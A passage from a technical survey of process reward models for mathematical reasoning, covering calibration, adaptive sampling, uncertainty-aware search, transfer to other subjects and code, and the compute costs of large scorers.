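The method is called quantile regression. For a percentile β, a predicted rate r and an observed rate p, the training loss is β(p − r) if the prediction is too low and (1 − β)(r − p) if it is too high. For the 10th percentile, predicting 0.2 too low gives a loss of 0.02, and predicting 0.2 too high gives a loss of 0.18. Because the loss is nine times as large for overestimates, training lowers the prediction until the true rate should fall below it only about 10% of the time.

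The "after" columns of the table use the 50th percentile. The error fell in all twelve cases and fell most on AIME, even though the correction used only MATH problems.

A low average error on AIME is easy to achieve, though, because a scorer that always gave scores near zero would be nearly right. A second measure in the study gives each range of scores equal weight, however few steps fall into it, and by that measure the corrected error on AIME is still between 0.13 and 0.40. The rare high scores on hard problems therefore remain unreliable, and someone deciding whether to trust an answer would rely on those scores.

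### Choosing how many solutions to sample

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To have at least one correct solution with probability C, a generator needs this many attempts, rounded up:

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With C = 0.99, the rule gives 7 solutions if p is 0.5, 17 if p is 0.25 and 44 if p is 0.1. Park and colleagues set p to the corrected PRM's 10th-percentile estimate for the problem, made before the generator had written anything, and capped N at 64. They chose a low percentile because an average would be too high for many problems, which would then get too few solutions.

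The rule is meant to put a correct solution among the candidates, but a PRM must still pick it. The accompanying theorem assumes perfect selection, no cap, and new problems that resemble the calibration problems. Even then, if the 10th-percentile estimate is accurate, the theorem guarantees only a 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%, chance of success.

This table compares the rule with ordinary Best-of-64 on MATH-500. In both cases the original PRM picked the answer.

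| Generator | One solution | Best-of-64 | Adaptive number | Average solutions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 75.4% | 16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 22 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 85.7% | 20 |

The rule used 36% to 77% fewer samples and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On AIME it used at most 9% fewer, because nearly every problem looked hard enough to need the full 64. Changes in accuracy there ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 9. A small cut in samples can hardly explain changes that large, so they probably reflect chance on a set of only 60 problems.

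With the uncorrected PRM, the rule set the number of solutions at about one per problem, and the benefit of Best-of-N disappeared. This is a weak baseline, because the Qwen PRM scored almost every problem above 0.99 before any solution steps were written. Those scores are unsurprising, since the model checks steps for mistakes and there were no steps yet to check.

The uncorrected Math-Shepherd PRM is a fairer comparison. It used between five and six solutions per MATH-500 problem. With the two Qwen generators, it gave slightly higher accuracy than the corrected version and used fewer samples. The correction helped more with the other four generators.

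Park and colleagues also applied the rule to beam search, where it changes how many partial solutions the search keeps or how many next steps it tries. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, one version used 37% of the usual number of generations and raised accuracy from 82.8% to 87.4%. These searches took so much computation that the team ran each only once, so the gains in accuracy are less certain than the reduction in generations.

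A third PRM in the study, ReasonEval-7B, was fairly well calibrated from the start but ranked solutions poorly. When it picked from 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 62.8%, well below the 75.6% for a single solution.

### The same steps with different generators

No single score can be calibrated for every generator. Suppose one generator finishes the flamingo problem correctly from the first step in 3 of 8 attempts, and a stronger one does so from the same first step in all 8. The PRM reads the same text in both cases, so it gives the same score. The calibrated score would be 0.375 for the first generator and 1 for the second. The score that minimizes the squared error across the two is 0.69, which is off by 0.31 for each.

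The results above show the same problem. The uncorrected Qwen PRM's scores led to the same number of solutions being requested from all six generators, although their accuracy with one solution ranged from 23% to 80%. *$V_0$* (2026) shows formally that a reward model given only the problem treats all generators as equally capable, so it can't distinguish a problem that is hard for a weak model from one that is hard for a strong model. The paper addresses this by also giving the reward model information about the generator.

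Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a score into two parts. Let r be the score, q₁ the success rate of the generator that produced the training labels, and q₂ the success rate of the generator in use. Then:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

If a PRM gives a step 0.9, but the generator used to label its training data succeeds from that step 80% of the time and the current generator only 50% of the time, the score is 0.4 too high. Of that error, 0.1 comes from the PRM and 0.3 from the change of generator. Qiao and colleagues call these PRM uncertainty and policy uncertainty. More or better training data can reduce PRM uncertainty, but policy uncertainty would remain even if the PRM predicted its training labels perfectly.

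Their tests use problems with images, such as geometry diagrams and charts, so the results may not carry over to text-only mathematics. When the labels came from the same family of generators, the PRM's errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were larger on a geometry collection left out of training. When the continuations came from a weak generator with 2 billion parameters, the scores were too high on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

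Their method, BayesianPRM, addresses the two parts in turn. Several small output layers on one language model each score the step. A second network weights these layers by how reliable it estimates each one to be for that step. The method then multiplies the weight of each score r by exp(−r/b), where a smaller constant b makes the correction stronger, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two layers with equal weights give 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.65. With b = 0.5, the weights become 0.35 and 0.65, and the average falls to 0.61.

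Across four benchmarks, the average calibration error fell from 0.26 with a standard PRM to 0.19 with the downward adjustment. The average accuracy of Best-of-16 rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for majority voting. The adjustment can offset a general tendency to overestimate, but it uses no information about the current generator, so a weak and a strong generator still get the same score for the same steps.

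### Scorers that output a distribution

A PRM can also output a measure of how uncertain its estimate is. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a scorer called BetaPRM that outputs two numbers for each step. The mean μ is the estimated success rate, and the concentration κ describes how tightly the plausible rates cluster around it. Together they define a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, with standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). For a mean of 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.22 if κ is 3 and 0.06 if κ is 47.

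The training data give K, the number of successes among N = 16 continuations from each step. Ordinary training on soft labels treats K/N as an exact target, although it is only a rough estimate of the chance of success. BetaPRM is instead trained to make the observed count probable under its predicted distribution. A high κ fits best when steps that look alike to the model produce counts close to its prediction, and a low κ fits best when those counts vary widely. An extra penalty discourages a high κ when μ is far from K/N.

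Li and colleagues used the uncertainty to save computation in Best-of-16:

1. The generator writes a small batch of solutions, and BetaPRM gives each one a score and a margin of uncertainty.
2. The search stops if the leader's score minus its margin is higher than every other solution's score plus its margin.
3. Otherwise, the program takes the rival with the highest upper limit. It cuts that solution at the first step that looks bad, or at the most uncertain step if none does, and has the generator continue from there.
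4. The program repeats the comparison until it can stop or has used all 16 attempts.

Suppose the leader scores 0.80 with a margin of 0.05 and its only rival scores 0.65. If the rival's margin is also 0.05, the search stops because the rival's upper limit of 0.70 is below the leader's lower limit of 0.75. If the rival's margin is 0.15, its upper limit is 0.80, so the search continues.

The tests again used problems with images. The method used 16.76% to 33.57% fewer tokens than ordinary Best-of-16 and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. When both scorers chose from the same 16 solutions, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model.

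It is less clear how much of this comes from κ. Li and colleagues ran the same search with a standard PRM, using √(μ(1 − μ)) in place of the learned uncertainty. Accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons and token use was higher in seven, but switching PRMs changed the scorer's mean estimates as well as its uncertainty.

BetaPRM models the scorer's uncertainty but doesn't account for a change of generator. When Qiao and colleagues tested it, its average calibration error was 0.29, worse than the standard PRM's 0.26, yet it chose slightly better answers (55.7% against 55.0%). A method can therefore improve selection while making the scores less accurate as probabilities.

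Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, estimate the whole range of plausible success rates. Quantile regression covers only the percentiles chosen before training, and because it fits each one separately, its estimate for the 80th percentile can be lower than its estimate for the 70th. The new method instead uses optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions of single numbers, this matches each percentile of one to the same percentile of the other. The method learns such a mapping from the PRM's internal representation of each step, so it can estimate any percentile, and a higher percentile never gets a lower estimate.

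Using the full distribution instead of its average also changes how many solutions to sample. Suppose a problem's success rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, for which the earlier formula gives 7 attempts to reach a 99% chance of at least one correct solution. But if the rate is really 0.1, all 7 attempts will fail 48% of the time. Averaging the chance of success over both possibilities gives 38 attempts for the same target.

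Ma and colleagues used the same six generators and Qwen PRM as the 2025 study. On average, their method cut the Brier score by 44% on MATH problems and 66% on AIME, compared with 25% and 47% for quantile regression. The MATH figures include problems from the training set, so the AIME result is the better test. On AIME, the calibration error was still between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six generators.

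This comparison does not show that optimal transport beats the original correction, because it used a simpler version of quantile regression that left the PRM unchanged. That version did far worse on AIME than the fine-tuned version had in the earlier study. The uncorrected errors also differ between the two studies, so their figures are not directly comparable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can't fix a PRM that ranks poorly and that it is sensitive to a change in the type of problem.

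### Searching with uncertain scores

A misleading score does more damage during a search than in Best-of-N, because the search may discard the only partial solutions that could still succeed. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that searches guided by a scorer beat plain repeated sampling when the number of samples was small, but eventually fell behind as it grew. This happened with both generators they tested, on both GSM8K and MATH, and the problem was worse on hard and unfamiliar problems.

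In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to detect unreliable scores by scoring each step several times and measuring how much the scores vary. They use dropout, which switches off a different random part of the PRM on each pass. In one of their examples, the Math-Shepherd PRM scored a step containing a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. The standard deviation was about 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one.

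The search method from Song and colleagues runs extra passes on uncertain steps that could still compete with the best reliable one. It then divides the next attempts among the candidates according to their average scores. Most of the benefit came from the first seven passes. On the team's hardware, a pass took 32 milliseconds and writing a step took 571, so seven passes add about 40% to the time for each step. The team reports higher accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 than other search methods achieve with the same amount of computation.

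Repeated scoring can reveal only errors that vary from pass to pass. The theoretical argument for the method rests on the assumption that the scores are right on average, which conflicts with the consistent overestimation found in 2025. *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning* (2025) notes that a score with low uncertainty can be wrong. It adds that uncertainty estimates help little when the scorer is weak, as the paper's own scorers were on MATH.

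### Deciding when to abstain

Uncertainty estimates can also show which of a scorer's verdicts to ignore. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K. The model wrote ten critiques of each step, each ending in a verdict, and the researchers measured how much the verdicts varied.

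This measure separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68, which is better than the five alternatives tested but far from reliable. The PR-AUC of 0.885 is less impressive than it looks because 78.6% of the verdicts were right. The judge was also weak at the task, since only 11.2% of the steps contained an error and a judge that approved every step would have been right 88.8% of the time.

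Some applications need a guarantee, for example that at most 10% of the accepted solutions are wrong. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) calculates that establishing this limit with 90% confidence, while choosing among 20 possible thresholds, requires at least 51 solutions with known answers that score above the threshold, all of them correct. With fewer, the chance that all of them would be correct even if the true error rate were 10% is too high.

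In one of its tests, a generator was wrong on 8.9% of problems and the user had 74 solved problems for calibration. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 8.9% would require 58 of the 74 solutions to score above the threshold and all be correct. About seven of the 74 were wrong, and the scorer's AUROC was only about 0.6, so it was unlikely to rank all seven below those 58. A scorer that ranks this poorly will usually have to abstain on every problem, however carefully the user calibrates it.

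## Does the accuracy hold on harder problems, other generators and other subjects?

PRMs lose accuracy on harder mathematics, on the long reasoning of newer generators, and on subjects far from mathematics. How much they lose depends on the training labels and the base model. Newer generators usually work on harder problems and also write differently, so few experiments isolate the effect of a single change.

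### Harder problems

The table gives the F1 scores that Zhang and colleagues reported for finding the first error on the four ProcessBench problem sets, from easiest to hardest.

| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
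| 7B PRM trained on Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| o1-mini as judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The largest Qwen PRM loses 16 points between grade-school problems (GSM8K) and olympiad problems (Omni-MATH). The share of errors it locates falls from 78.7% to 64.8%, and the share of sound solutions it rejects rises even more, from about one in fifty to one in five. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, by contrast, still passes 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but locates only 4% of the errors, down from 46% on GSM8K.

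Some of the decline may come from the benchmark. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions, which have more steps where the error could be, and the human annotators disagreed more about them. Even o1-mini loses 11 points, so these factors could explain much of the largest PRM's loss, but not the 55 points lost by the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd.

A lack of olympiad problems in training doesn't explain that collapse either. The PRM trained on PRM800K had the same base model and only MATH problems in its training data, yet it kept about two thirds of its score. Label quality is a more likely cause, because Monte Carlo labels become less reliable when the completer rarely reaches the answer. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels.

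Hard2Verify, the test on recent olympiad problems, is much harder. Pandit and colleagues drew its 80 problems from ten competitions. About 78% of its solutions answer open-ended problems, compared with 10% in ProcessBench, so most have no short answer to check. The table gives F1 scores for three tasks: finding the first error, deciding whether a solution contains any error, and judging every step.

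| Scorer | First error | Any error | Every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 69.7 | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 64.9 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 32.5 | 57.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 8.4 | 29.8 | 34.1 |

A score of 37.3 at finding the first error is not necessarily worse than chance, because a random guess would rarely pick the exact step. Pandit and colleagues describe the Qwen PRMs as far worse than random guessing on this task, but they take 50 as the chance level, which suits only the two yes-or-no tasks. The larger Qwen PRM does somewhat better than chance at judging whether a solution contains any error.

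Its score for judging every step is low because it accepts too many wrong steps. The published averages imply that it accepted about 90% of the correct steps and 78% of the wrong ones. The grading rules are partly responsible, because they count steps that depend on an earlier mistake as wrong, and most PRMs were never trained on such steps. But the rules can't explain the low score for finding the first error, where the larger PRM scored less than half of its ProcessBench average.

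Judges can also overlook a missing justification. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input. The annotators rejected the step, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model acting as judge, accepted it. PRMs mostly learn from problems with short answers, where an unproved claim doesn't make the final answer wrong if the claim is true. The drop from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify therefore reflects a stricter standard of proof and stronger generators as well as harder problems.

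Judges that write out their reasoning can reason for longer about a difficult proof, which a PRM that scores a solution in a single pass cannot do. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for judging every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6. By contrast, a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single check.

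### Stronger generators

A PRM learns from the mistakes of particular generators, and stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to detect. In Hard2Verify, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged solutions by all three models. Claude's errors were the easiest for all three to catch, and Claude also got the fewest solutions fully correct, 4 out of 72.

Training PRMs on new kinds of mistakes can help them on unfamiliar tasks. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a generator to write errors that a PRM would miss, while training the PRM to detect them. This PRM raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest PRM baseline, and by 5.3 points on tasks unlike the training data. The larger gain on unfamiliar tasks suggests that fixed training sets cover too narrow a range of errors.

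Leading generators now solve most of the problems on which PRMs were trained, so a scorer has less room to improve results. Even with the 7-billion-parameter generator from the Best-of-8 tests, perfect selection would have beaten majority voting on MATH by only 4.9 points.

The share of flagged solutions that contain an error depends on how common errors are. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the largest Qwen PRM located 74.2% of the errors and passed 88.2% of the error-free solutions. If half of all solutions were flawed, about 86% of the solutions it flagged would contain an error.

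If a generator makes a mistake in only 20 of 1,000 solutions, the PRM would, at the same rates, flag about 15 of those 20 and 116 of the 980 sound ones. Only 11% of its warnings would be right, and the true figure could be lower if the remaining mistakes are subtler than those in ProcessBench. Published accuracy figures should therefore include the share of flawed solutions in the test, and users need to know that share for the generator they are using.

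### Long reasoning and corrected mistakes

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 first write a long thinking trace, in which they may try several approaches and go back to fix mistakes. They then write a short, orderly response. Most PRMs learned from text that resembles the response.

The usual way of labelling the first error assumes that a solution can never become correct again after a mistake, which conflicts with solutions that correct themselves. Jia and colleagues write this assumption as y_(t+1) ≥ y_t, where y_t is 1 if the solution contains an error by step t and 0 otherwise. Their main analysis leaves out self-correcting solutions.

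Suppose a generator counts 18 pink flamingos in step 2, corrects this to 12 in step 3 because a third of them were taken away, and then reaches the right answer, 24. Under the formal rule, the solution stays wrong from step 2 onwards, even though the final argument is sound. Treating the correction as a repair would mean returning the label from 1 (wrong) to 0, which the rule forbids.

The conflict also affects Best-of-N. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the corrected solution 0.99, 0.23, 0.95 and 0.97. The minimum is 0.23 and the product is 0.21. A wrong solution that scores 0.75 on each of four steps has a minimum of 0.75 and a product of 0.32, so both rules select it over the corrected one. The last-step rule selects the corrected solution, but it ignores any earlier mistake that the generator never fixed.

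Many PRMs are trained on few examples of corrected mistakes. PRM800K and the Qwen team's own data have no labels after the first bad step. *VersaPRM* let its labelling model count a step that corrects an earlier mistake as good, but then discarded everything after the first bad step. Monte Carlo labels avoid part of the problem, because a step with a mistake can still get a good label if the completer repairs it.

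A judge that reads the whole trace may therefore do better. In *Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 55,425 pairs of verdicts about traces from seven reasoning models. Each pair contained a strong model's verdict and a contradictory one from a weak model. On traces for GSM8K and another set of word problems, the judge's F1 was 6.26% higher than that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The judge had trained on the same kind of trace and the PRM had not, so the gap can't be attributed to self-correction alone.

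### What ReasonFlux-PRM changed

In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing PRMs can recognize good thinking traces. They had each PRM rank 59,000 traces by average step score, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each PRM's top 1,000. If a PRM picks better traces, the fine-tuned model should solve more problems. One of the tests, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 PhD-level science questions.

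| Selection of the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, thinking traces | 33.3% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, final responses | 36.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| Human selection | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

The Math-Shepherd PRM did slightly worse than random selection. The largest Qwen PRM did much better than random, so its scores for the traces clearly contained some useful information. Zou and colleagues attribute its remaining weakness to the mismatch in format, partly because it did better when it scored only the final responses. But that improvement amounts to one AIME problem, four MATH-500 problems and three GPQA questions, which is weak evidence.

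Their own PRM learned from about 10,000 selected examples that included both the trace and the response. Each thinking step received three training signals:

- **Alignment** measures how similar the step's text is to the matching step of the final response.
- **Quality** is a judgment by a strong model, such as GPT-4o, of whether the step is logically sound.
- **Coherence** compares the step's similarity to the previous step with the similarity of steps from unrelated traces.

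Similarity in wording is a poor guide to correctness. "There are 18 pink flamingos" and "there are 12 pink flamingos" are almost the same sentence, so a wrong step could score well on alignment. The quality signal is the most likely to detect such a mistake.

Another signal covers the whole trace. A strong model summarizes the trace's strategy, another model uses it to attempt the problem several times, and the share of correct attempts becomes the target. This rewards a good plan even if the trace contains a false start. When Zou and colleagues cut this signal's weight in trace selection from 1 to 0.1, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 81.2%.

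The reported gains average 12.1% in fine-tuning, 4.5% in reinforcement learning and 6.3% in selecting among several answers. The fine-tuning gain depends heavily on the baseline. Across the three tests in the table and AIME 2025, it averaged 4.7 points over human selection and 7.3 points over the largest Qwen PRM. The AIME sets are also very small. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model trained with the new PRM reached 94.8% on MATH-500, compared with 92.8% with the smaller Qwen PRM and 89.6% with rule-based rewards.

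ReasonFlux-PRM is useful for training on long traces, but that does not make it better at checking proofs. In Hard2Verify, its 7-billion-parameter version scored 28.7 at finding the first error, while the Qwen PRM of the same size scored 32.5.

### Science and general questions

A small test by Lightman and colleagues gave the first sign that PRMs might transfer to other subjects. It used 234 questions from new US school examinations and mathematics contests, with 100 solutions to each. Their PRM chose the right answer for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

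The PRM solved about 27 more questions than majority voting, and 20 of these were in mathematics (17 contest problems and 3 calculus questions). Another five were in chemistry and two in physics, out of 105 science questions. This is modest evidence that the scores still work on quantitative science, but it doesn't show whether they work on other subjects.

*VersaPRM* tested mathematics PRMs in 14 subjects, with about 150 college-level multiple-choice questions in each. It sampled 16 solutions per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared weighted voting with majority voting. The table shows the gain over majority voting, in percentage points, for two mathematics PRMs in eight of the subjects.

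| Subject | Majority voting | Math-Shepherd PRM | Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Psychology | 61.6% | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.67 | +0.20 |

One question is worth about 0.7 points, so most of the gains outside mathematics, physics and chemistry are one question or less. Majority voting got nearly two thirds of the law questions wrong, which suggests the gain there is small more because the scorer is weak than because there was little room to improve.

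The researchers then trained a PRM on 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions from all 14 subjects. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was given the correct answers, labelled the steps. The researchers checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. Even so, the new PRM beat the mathematics PRMs in every subject. In law, it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM.

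The new PRM also helped with a much stronger generator, DeepSeek-R1. In a preliminary test limited to law, weighted voting over 16 solutions did slightly better with the new PRM than with the Qwen PRM, and slightly better than majority voting.

### From mathematics to code

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues found much better transfer to programming. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each PRM then chose among programs written by three generators. The table shows accuracy averaged over four code benchmarks.

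| Generator | No selection | Majority voting | Mathematics PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% | 65.2% |

The mathematics PRM beat the code PRM in eight of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied two. However, its average lead over majority voting shrank from 4.7 points with the weakest generator to 1.1 with QwQ. Majority voting may also be a weak baseline for code, because two correct programs can look quite different.

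It is less clear that mathematical training caused the gains. The base model was a large general-purpose model that was already fairly capable with code, and the comparison does not include that model without PRM training. The mathematics data had also been filtered to keep only steps for which several models gave matching error labels, so cleaner labels may have compensated for the unfamiliar subject.

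Chen and colleagues suggest that PRMs recognize patterns of reasoning common to mathematics and code. They compared responses by how strongly each activated the weights of a reference model. Mathematics and code responses chosen by the two PRMs resembled each other more than unselected responses did (30.95 against 26.75 on their scale). In one example, steps in which the generator reconsidered its work received higher scores. A preference for such steps could help in both subjects, but it could also reward text that only looks careful.

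### Training on formally checked steps

If the skill of checking an inference carries over between subjects, a PRM could learn it from problems with exact labels. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* with a method called FoVer. Language models wrote solutions in formal notation, and two programs, Z3 for logic and Isabelle for proofs, checked each step.

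Suppose a problem has three premises, "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A is true". The first step of a solution correctly derives B. The second step concludes C from B but cites "A implies B" instead of "B implies C". Z3 checks this step by searching for a case in which B and the cited rule are true but C is false. Such a case exists, so the step gets the label "incorrect", even though C follows from the original premises.

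The training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong, and its mathematical part uses only grade-school problems. Training on it raised the AUROC for judging single steps in ProcessBench from 0.674 to 0.773 for a Llama model and from 0.759 to 0.858 for a Qwen model. The improvement held on hard problems. The trained Qwen model scored 0.866 on GSM8K and 0.845 on Omni-MATH. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and judging one step is easier than finding the first error exactly. Some of the larger declines in ProcessBench F1 may therefore come from thresholds that don't suit harder problems.

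Kamoi and colleagues also had the PRMs choose among seven solutions on tasks unlike the training data. Natural-language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the three reasoning puzzles involve schedules, swapped objects and sorting words. The table compares each model before and after training.

| Task | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
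|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language inference | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |
| General knowledge without mathematics | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |

The Llama model improved clearly on the first two tasks, but the Qwen model hardly changed. Neither model's change on general knowledge was statistically significant. The gains from formal training therefore depend on the base model as well as the task.

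Exact labels can also make a PRM too strict. In one solution, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44 without affecting the answer. The Llama model scored this step 1.00 before training and 0.68 afterwards.

Planning problems are another source of exact labels. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes about one million steps from eleven kinds of planning problem, all labelled by fixed rules.

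### Why transfer fails

Poor transfer could come from narrow training data, reliance on familiar wording, or missing knowledge of the subject. *VersaPRM* provides the best evidence about narrow data. It trained one PRM on the mathematics questions in its dataset and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. Both saw the same question format, but the one trained on the mixed sample performed better, even on mathematics. Learning the format therefore can't explain the whole improvement, although the second PRM may have learned either facts about the other subjects or more general features of good reasoning.

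The FoVer results make reliance on familiar wording less convincing as a general explanation. The Llama model was trained on formal symbols and still improved on tasks in ordinary English. In a further test, training only on formal proofs raised its accuracy on a logic benchmark from 39.2% to 44.0%. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) points to a different superficial cue. It reports that existing rewards, including the scores of two PRMs, mainly reflect whether the final answer is right and give too little weight to the reasoning. A scorer that depends on recognizing the right answer would do poorly in an unfamiliar subject.

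Missing knowledge may explain why mathematics PRMs help more in some subjects than in others. They help with physics, chemistry and code, where many steps can be checked by calculation or logic, but much less with law and history, where a step may depend on a fact that the model never learned. The FoVer results for Llama are similar, with gains on inference and puzzles but none on general knowledge.

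In *VersaPRM*, a PRM built on a Qwen mathematics model also benefited less from the mixed training data than one built on a general Llama model. The researchers attribute this to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. However, Llama models generated and labelled the solutions, which may have given the Llama PRM an advantage.

By contrast, Kamoi and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K scored 62.0% on general knowledge, compared with 58.0% for an ordinary Qwen model without PRM training. The difference is ten questions out of 250, and the two scorers started from different models, since the PRM was built on the specialized mathematics version of Qwen.

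The experiments show that training on a wider range of subjects helps, but not whether mathematics PRMs struggle in other subjects because they lack knowledge or because the style of argument is unfamiliar. A more direct test would give a mathematics PRM the relevant statute or historical facts along with each solution. If its choices improved, missing knowledge would be the main problem. Rewriting the solutions in a different style without changing their content would test the effect of wording.

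## Why are very large scorers impractical in deployment?

A 72-billion-parameter scorer needs about ten times as much memory and computation as a 7-billion-parameter generator whose answers it checks. In the Best-of-8 tests described earlier, replacing a 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 72-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Whether that gain justifies the extra memory and computation depends on what else the same hardware could be used for.

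### Memory

Models usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a PRM with 72 billion parameters takes up 144 GB and one with 7 billion takes up 14 GB. A scorer also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the solutions. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center GPU, has 80 GB. The small PRM and a generator of the same size fit on one card, while the large PRM needs two cards to itself. The large PRM must also stay loaded on those cards between requests, because reloading 144 GB takes time.

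vLLM's deployment guide *Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B*, for the 72-billion-parameter ORM from the same family, specifies at least four 32 GB accelerator cards. Together they hold 128 GB, which is less than the weights alone, so the stated minimum looks too low. The guide's alternative is a single card with CPU offloading, which requires less hardware but slows every pass because most of the weights stay in ordinary memory and have to be copied to the card when needed.

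Storing each parameter in one byte would cut the memory requirement to 72 GB. This rounding can shift the scores, so a user would have to recheck the scorer's accuracy and calibration.

### Computation

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard rule of thumb that a model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, so processing T tokens takes about 2PT operations. The rule applies to tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, but it leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones.

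Suppose a 7-billion-parameter generator writes eight solutions of 1,000 tokens each. This takes 8 × 2 × 7 billion × 1,000 = 112 trillion operations. Scoring the solutions with a 72-billion-parameter model takes another 1,152 trillion. The total of 1,264 trillion is 11.3 times the computation used to write the solutions, and would be enough to generate 90 solutions and take a majority vote instead.

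Scoring multiplies total compute by 1 + (scorer parameters / generator parameters), regardless of the number or length of the solutions. The table applies this to eight solutions.

| Generator | Scorer | Total computation, relative to generation alone | Solutions for the same computation without a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.2 times | 10 |
| 7 billion | 7 billion | 2 times | 16 |
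| 7 billion | 72 billion | 11.3 times | 90 |
| 72 billion | 7 billion | 1.1 times | 9 |
| 72 billion | 72 billion | 2 times | 16 |

Scoring with the large PRM instead of the small one adds as much computation per problem as generating 74 more solutions. It raises accuracy by 1.7 points, or one more correct answer in about 59 problems, so each additional correct answer takes as much computation as generating roughly 4,400 solutions.

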